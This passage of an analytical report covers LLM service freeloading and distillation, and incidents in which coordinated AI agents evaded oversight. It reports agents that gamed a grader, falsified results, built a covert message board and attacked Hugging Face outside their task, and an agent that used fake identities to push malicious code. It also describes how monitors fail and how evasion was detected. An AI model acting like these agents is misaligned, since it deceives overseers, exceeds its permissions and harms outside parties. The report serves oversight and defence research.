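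Distillers are only some of the people who use other people's accounts. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied open-source programs that turn free access to an AI service into a service that other software can use. One program converted the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a coding tool. A service called Poison Claude sold discounted access by combining promotional credits.

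The researchers examined 100 projects by hand and found 76 that met their definition. They then searched for similar descriptions and code, which brought the total to 513 projects drawing on 64 AI services. Of the 513 projects, 93.0% first appeared in 2026. The market has clearly grown, but perhaps not as fast as it appears, because older projects can stop working and disappear.

Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes from these programs to the AI services. On 304 of them (19.1%), the program could choose among accounts or rotate through them. Someone with several accounts could use the free allowance of each. Each request would appear legitimate if the system checked only whether the requesting account had any allowance left.

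Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Automated access was restricted by 57, but only 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. A service that doesn't forbid multiple accounts has a weaker basis for banning a group of accounts merely because it has linked them to each other.

Ten of the projects had 89.0% of all the stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, and 90 projects shared code history with others. A defender that learned to recognise traffic from a few popular programs might therefore cover much of this market. But stars measure interest, not use, so actual traffic could be distributed differently.

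The study excludes paid subscriptions and the APIs that companies sell to developers, so it doesn't measure the resale that most concerns Anthropic. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe that resale market in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to the advisory, Chinese developers use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and buy premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams.

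Criminals also buy resold access. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Closing the resale market might push some attackers towards open models, which they can run without a company monitoring their use.

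Resale also makes account histories less reliable, because one buyer's requests may pass through many accounts and one account may serve many buyers.

### Identity checks and tiered access

Anthropic responded to the February findings by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks make replacement accounts harder to get, but they also burden students, independent researchers and new companies, many of whom have little paperwork to prove who they are.

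Identity checks also create a privacy risk. People ask AI models about their health, their legal problems and their families. If a company stores identity documents with those conversations, a breach could expose both, and a government could demand both. The company could reduce the risk by having a separate firm check the documents and confirm only that a customer is real and has no other account. Even then, a verified customer could resell access or pass on the answers.

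Tiered access limits the checks to people who want more sensitive abilities. Anthropic already does this with Claude Mythos, and it now also treats some accounts differently based on when they were created. 许 reports that developer accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit Claude's earlier context in a conversation, a restriction meant to protect the model's reasoning.

This resembles the favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues studied, in which established users keep a function that newcomers don't get. Honest newcomers are still worse off, and some developers have had to change their software. Older accounts may become more valuable to resellers, so the company has to watch for sudden changes in how someone uses an old account.

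The three agencies recommend monitoring subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. This would probably catch many resellers, but it would also flag a small company that had just launched a successful product, so these signs are better grounds for asking questions than for banning someone.

### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Hiding a model's reasoning protects it from distillers without requiring anyone to prove their identity. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what their agents are doing. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, so if customers can't see it, the agent may continue for longer before anyone intervenes.

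The AI company can still read the reasoning, so it could run a monitor for its customers. Customers would then have to trust that monitor to detect things that matter to them, including mistakes that break no rule. Showing customers a summary of the reasoning might preserve some of the warning signs, but distillers would also find it somewhat useful.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. In theory, this has an advantage over refusal, because an operator who doesn't know the company has detected an account learns little and has less reason to replace it. But according to the same advisory, distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

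This remedy could harm honest customers more than a refusal would. A wrongly suspected customer would receive a worse answer without knowing it, and might rely on it in a program or a medical decision. The customer also couldn't appeal a judgment that the company had concealed. At the very least, a company should have much stronger evidence before altering answers than before imposing a temporary limit.

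### Comparing accounts within a company

Analysis across accounts has the best record of these remedies, since Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on it to recognise distillation campaigns. It doesn't require identity documents, but it can still identify users. Anthropic traced accounts to individual researchers, which shows how much a company can learn about the people behind ordinary requests.

The risk of wrongly connecting honest accounts to a suspicious network depends on how many traces the company requires. Suppose a shared payment method wrongly connects one honest account in 1,000, and coordinated timing one in 100. Among ten million honest accounts, the payment method alone would wrongly connect 10,000. If the two errors were independent, requiring both traces would reduce this to 100. But people who work in the same office may share a card and keep the same hours, so the real number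 would be higher.

OpenAI's practice of banning whole networks makes such mistakes more harmful, because one wrong connection can affect many accounts. A company could reduce the harm by restricting the accounts it is less sure belong to a network while a person reviews them. That would give some distillers more time, but a few extra hours rarely matter much when the harm accumulates over millions of exchanges. Those hours might matter a great deal in an attempted break-in, so the company may need to suspend the accounts involved before reviewing them.

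### Sharing signals between companies

The agencies' advisory describes distillers who spread their work over different providers and switch automatically to another route when one blocks them. It recommends comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one interface).

AI companies already share some information about misuse. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms supported Anthropic's attributions. Johnson reports that OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because other companies' models had the same weakness.

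A company can share a suspicious payment method or network address without revealing what anyone wrote. These signals help less against splitting, because companies might have to compare the content of requests to discover that the parts belong together. A wrong entry on a shared list could lock an honest customer out of several services, so customers would need a way to have it corrected everywhere.

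Competition law is another obstacle to sharing information. AI companies are unsure how much antitrust guidance allows, according to The Slop News. Some caution is reasonable, because a group of large companies that jointly decides whom to exclude could also exclude a legitimate competitor.

### Who supplies the evidence

The companies that accuse others of distillation compete with the companies they accuse, and they also have policy aims. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. According to 新智元, OpenAI has called on Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls. Such measures would hinder the accused companies.

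Outsiders can check very little of the evidence. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence connecting the July campaign to Moonshot and declined to provide more "for security reasons". That reason is plausible, since publishing the traces would show operators what to hide, but it leaves readers relying on the company's word. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 had the same weakness.

People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* was openly ironic about AI companies complaining of data theft. It also reports that Google counted over 100,000 requests in one campaign against its Gemini model and called this theft of intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American advisory on 9 September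 as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

American officials have supported the companies' account. ASIS International quotes a White House memo that refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The agencies' advisory adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three developers that Anthropic named in February. But the American government has its own interest in the contest with China, and the advisory contains at least one apparent error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out in August 2025 or later.

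The companies' financial interests don't all favour exaggeration. Distillers pay for much of what they take, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. Anthropic says doing nothing would have been easier. Meta faced a similar conflict over suspected fraudsters' advertisements, and its internal limits on lost revenue favoured leaving them up.

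The evidence is also stronger for some claims than for others. An AI company can directly observe that thousands of accounts share payment methods and send similar prompts. It has to infer who directs them, and it knows still less about how much the copied data contributed to a competitor's model. Whether swarms can defeat monitors depends mainly on the evidence of coordination, which would hold even if Anthropic had blamed the wrong developer.

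Hou and colleagues, who work at a university in Wuhan, provide some independent support for that claim. Their study confirms from public code that programs for rotating accounts are readily available, though it doesn't concern distillation. An independent auditor could go further by examining a sample of the accounts a company had linked and a sample of those it had cleared. The auditor could then estimate how often the company links honest people by mistake and how many coordinated accounts it misses, without publishing the traces the company uses.

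## Many agents running the same model

When Anthropic and OpenAI investigate distillation, they have to infer which accounts belong together. A company whose own agents coordinate should have an easier job, because it started them all and can record what they do. Yet in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's own agents worked together for days, and hundreds of them attacked another company, before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

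### A message board among isolated agents

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to turn that flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against such work that customers' models have, to see what the models could do without them. The agents worked in separate environments without internet access and weren't supposed to communicate, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

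Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other in the package service. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned in these messages.

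Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

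Most of the agents were trying to fool an automated task grader. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed the grader would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information about how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in this information. The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to get round the transcript check, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's grader never read the transcripts.

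The agents shared what they learned far faster than a crowd of spammers could. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read data from a Hugging Face server. Another reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part. Some agents with little working time left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the others useful information.

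No single agent directed the group, although one came close. It issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. It had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task, which passed on its notes because its successor could run for longer.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, on the grounds that the task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

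### Seven weeks of warnings

The July board was a second version. Agents had left their first message in the package service on 12 May, during training. OpenAI received several warnings before it recognised the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
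| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the research network | Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found the board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service under heavy use by agents | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and replaced it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
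| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The clean-up erased the board only as a side effect, because the replacement service started empty. Responders had found the board nine days earlier, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know it existed or why communication between agents mattered. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages.

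The clean-up also couldn't remove what the model had learned. The research model had trained while the first board was in use. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, had risen sharply. Replacing a service is a reasonable response to a software fault, but it is much less effective when the next agents already tend to look for a way to communicate.

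The incident provides little evidence about whether variants can eventually get past a working monitor, because the production safeguards were off and the agents didn't have to find actions that those safeguards would miss. It is much better evidence of a failure to connect observations across runs and teams. People or tools noticed parts of the group's activity at least three times before the breach, but nobody put them together.

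Better detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because the responders on 27 June correctly identified what the agents were doing but judged that they didn't have to stop the run. The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, by which time the agents had gained control of much of the surrounding infrastructure.

### Would the present monitor have caught it?

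OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The monitor could plausibly have raised an alert before data from a Hugging Face server was first exposed at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. That was about 60 hours after the first message on the rebuilt board, so the monitor would have had around 36 hours to raise the alert. It would also have had plenty of evidence. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board, and one agent described the board in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents".

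But OpenAI's report gives no figures to support the claim, and the test it implies is easy. The company revised the monitor after the incident, when it knew what the agents had done. It acknowledges that hindsight improved its reviews of old transcripts, but doesn't say whether it used the same lessons to revise the monitor. If it did, the test is like checking a spam filter against the messages used to train it. Vargas and colleagues' classifier, for example, did much worse on influence campaigns that were new to it.

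The false alarm rate matters as well. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents that week, and a monitor that alerted staff to every tenth one would also have caught the incident, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. OpenAI could make the claim much more convincing by running the monitor on all its tests from the same week and publishing the number of alerts. A separate test on incidents that the monitor's developers hadn't studied would show how well it handles something new.

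An alert also has to lead to action. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, responders would probably have stopped the run on 27 June if they had regarded agents passing each other notes as dangerous rather than just odd. In this respect, the new rule may matter more than the better monitor.

OpenAI also tested its production safeguards on the incident. In preliminary experiments, a model that reviews certain actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript tested. When the models ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. These results suggest that the same models would be far less dangerous when customers use them, but the results too come from OpenAI and concern a failure it already knew about. Wijk and colleagues didn't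 assess any of the safeguards.

### One agent's leftovers

A second incident came to light that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs comparing seven models on two simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

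In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, which amounts to a Sybil attack on a human reviewer. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

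One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. A monitor that judged each run separately would have seen a new agent using existing accounts, and might have missed that an earlier agent had created them.

This also makes the numbers harder to interpret. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but AISI says the cases arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity, with only a handful elsewhere. The nine runs are therefore not independent evidence of how often the model behaves this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, although similar behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were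 dealing with real people.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor designed to watch these tests as they ran and is now adding one. As at OpenAI, the first useful signal came from network activity rather than from the agents' reasoning.

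### Why copies behave alike

Copies of one model differ mainly in what they have read during the task and in the tools around them. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic found several cases where this similarity led agents to make the same choice from a huge range of possibilities. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. When a group was asked to create something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

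Such conformity can turn a small mistake into a large one. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They all began sending requests many times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. If 1,000 agents met the same obstacle and set off alerts at once, they could overwhelm a review team in a similar way. But a reviewer who recognised that the alerts had one cause could deal with them together.

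Copies can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game in which each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny. Shutting down a message board therefore may not end the coordination, and a monitor that only searches for messages would miss this price matching.

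But copies don't always cooperate or duplicate each other's work. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program, and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model. The agents sabotaged each other, sometimes with malicious code disguised as another agent's. Mythos 5 agents eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

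In another, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code that the independent agents hadn't been told to search. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so copies of one model can search quite differently depending on how they divide the work.

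### Shared mistakes between different models

Using another company's model as the monitor may not solve the problem, because different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to have more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

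Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right. In its simplest form, their measure is

(o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of questions on which the models agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 83%, their similarity is about 0.5, roughly halfway between independence and complete agreement.

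Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. This trend is worrying for monitoring because companies will want to use their most capable models to review agents whose work weaker models can't follow.

A company that adds a second monitor may therefore gain less than it expects. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get past both. Correlated errors are also a problem with a swarm of copies, which can make it worse by sharing whatever gets through.

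These two studies measured answers to test questions and judgments of other models' answers, not how often a monitor misses an attack by a similar agent. A company could measure this directly by planting the same harmful actions in transcripts from several models and comparing what each monitor misses.

### Reading transcripts with a similar model

In the OpenAI investigation, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was far too much for three people to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack.

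Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It also made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They worried that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was. They found no example of Sol deliberately misleading them, but they couldn't rule it out. Different prompts helped somewhat.

It isn't clear that the resemblance caused these problems, because the investigators had no comparison with a different model, and any model might absorb the assumptions of a very long transcript. They also concluded that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. A similar model may still be a useful monitor, but the company shouldn't count its agreement as independent confirmation.

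Splitting the evidence among several reviewers can also lead them to the wrong conclusion. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If the same happens with monitors, a panel in which each member reads one agent's history could miss a swarm that one reviewer with the combined record would recognise.

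A monitor also needs an accurate record. At least 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7%, contained results the agents had falsified. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were obvious small tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they were targeting the automated grader, not human reviewers. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read logs other than the transcripts the investigators received. Either way, a monitor is safer relying on records made outside the environment that the agent can alter.

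### What a developer can connect

Similarity also helps defenders. The agents on the OpenAI board followed a common convention for starting messages, so investigators could use a simple text search to pick out about 1.2 million of 20 million entries and find nearly all the agents involved. Judo used one captured computer to work out what the rest of a botnet would send, and one message from the board similarly gave investigators a clue to what the others looked like.

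The investigators tested their coverage by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the records covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Companies trying to link distillers' accounts can't check how many accounts they missed, because they have no complete list to sample from.

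Comparing runs would also have made the group much easier to notice. If 20,000 isolated agents each had a one-in-1,000 chance per day of accidentally leaving something odd in the shared service, about 20 would do so each day, or two or three in any three-hour period. The main board attracted 53 agents in its first three hours. A reviewer might dismiss one agent's strange note as a harmless experiment, but would find it hard to explain away notes from 53 agents.

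Coordination is even easier to judge when agents are supposed to be isolated. They have no legitimate reason to write to each other, so almost any contact deserves investigation. On social media, a detector has to distinguish a fake campaign from people who really share a cause.

Monitors lose this advantage when agents are allowed to work as a team, because communication between the agents is no longer suspicious. The monitor has to judge what they are working on together. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the improvised boards arose partly because the models generalised from that training.

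Records are also less useful if they take too long to read. After the attack was over, the independent investigation took six days and about $400,000 worth of computing. A live monitor would have to compare much simpler signals across all agents, such as which runs write to the same place, and closely read only the records of groups that stand out.

### Changes since the incident

OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a reason to escalate an alert. It is also specifying who has the authority to pause a test, and building tools that can stop all runs of a given type at once. These measures address the failure of 27 June more directly than a stronger barrier around each agent would. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if paged staff don't respond.

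In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

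OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a move to offline training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries to find weaknesses. The reported results include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. This suggests that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone and need to watch for contact between agents even where it is supposed to be impossible.

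In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering it. In 35 seconds, 1,000 agents do about ten agent-hours of work, compared with more than 5,500 in the five and a half hours OpenAI took to begin stopping its tests on 19 July. However, the 35-second limit applies only after someone gives the order, and nobody gave one in June.

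Anthropic has instead given large teams of agents an official place to communicate. In September it used dozens of agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and according to Martin, it then repeated the work with 1,000. All the agents shared one database, so the company knew where to look for their messages. One classifier checked every command before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The classifier can block a dangerous step, but the later review is more likely to catch a plan spread over hundreds of steps that each look acceptable.

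The Fermat team could reach its goal by legitimate means, whereas many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. The team's good behaviour is therefore only modest evidence that an official channel prevents agents from creating unofficial ones. A harder test would be to give such a team some impossible tasks and see whether all its communication stays in the database.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

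A developer can see only what happens on its own systems. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, it did not know that they came from OpenAI, which had logs of the attack but had not yet discovered it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and OpenAI's systems appeared in its own evidence. The two companies connected their investigations within a day of comparing specific traces, nine days after the first breach.

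Even that case was fairly easy, because one company had run all the attacking agents. If the agents had been split evenly among five companies, each would have held a fifth of the record, and perhaps none would have seen enough to recognise a group. An operator can also deliberately split its agents this way, as GTG-1002 split its operation among sub-agents, or run some of them on open models that no developer monitors.

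Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three situations. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, but none can act on the whole system alone. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. From the first situation to the third, the available controls depend less on any single organisation and more on shared rules and public infrastructure. The report identifies standards for agent identity as one of the things still missing. These standards would let separate organisations tell whose agent they were dealing with, which is a form of linkage.

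A group of agents from different organisations may also behave differently from a single developer's team. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who each sent an agent to share something with other people's agents, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about people, and these problems varied considerably by model and setting. The study examined coordination and did not test monitors, but its results suggest that a monitor tuned to one company's agents could misjudge a mixed group.

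The AISI incident shows that evidence can be divided among several parties even when only one agent is acting. AISI had the agent's transcript, GitHub hosted the accounts it created, and the project's maintainer could see only the proposed code and the comments supporting it. The maintainer had to decide whether to accept the code without knowing that the supporters were all the same agent. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted.
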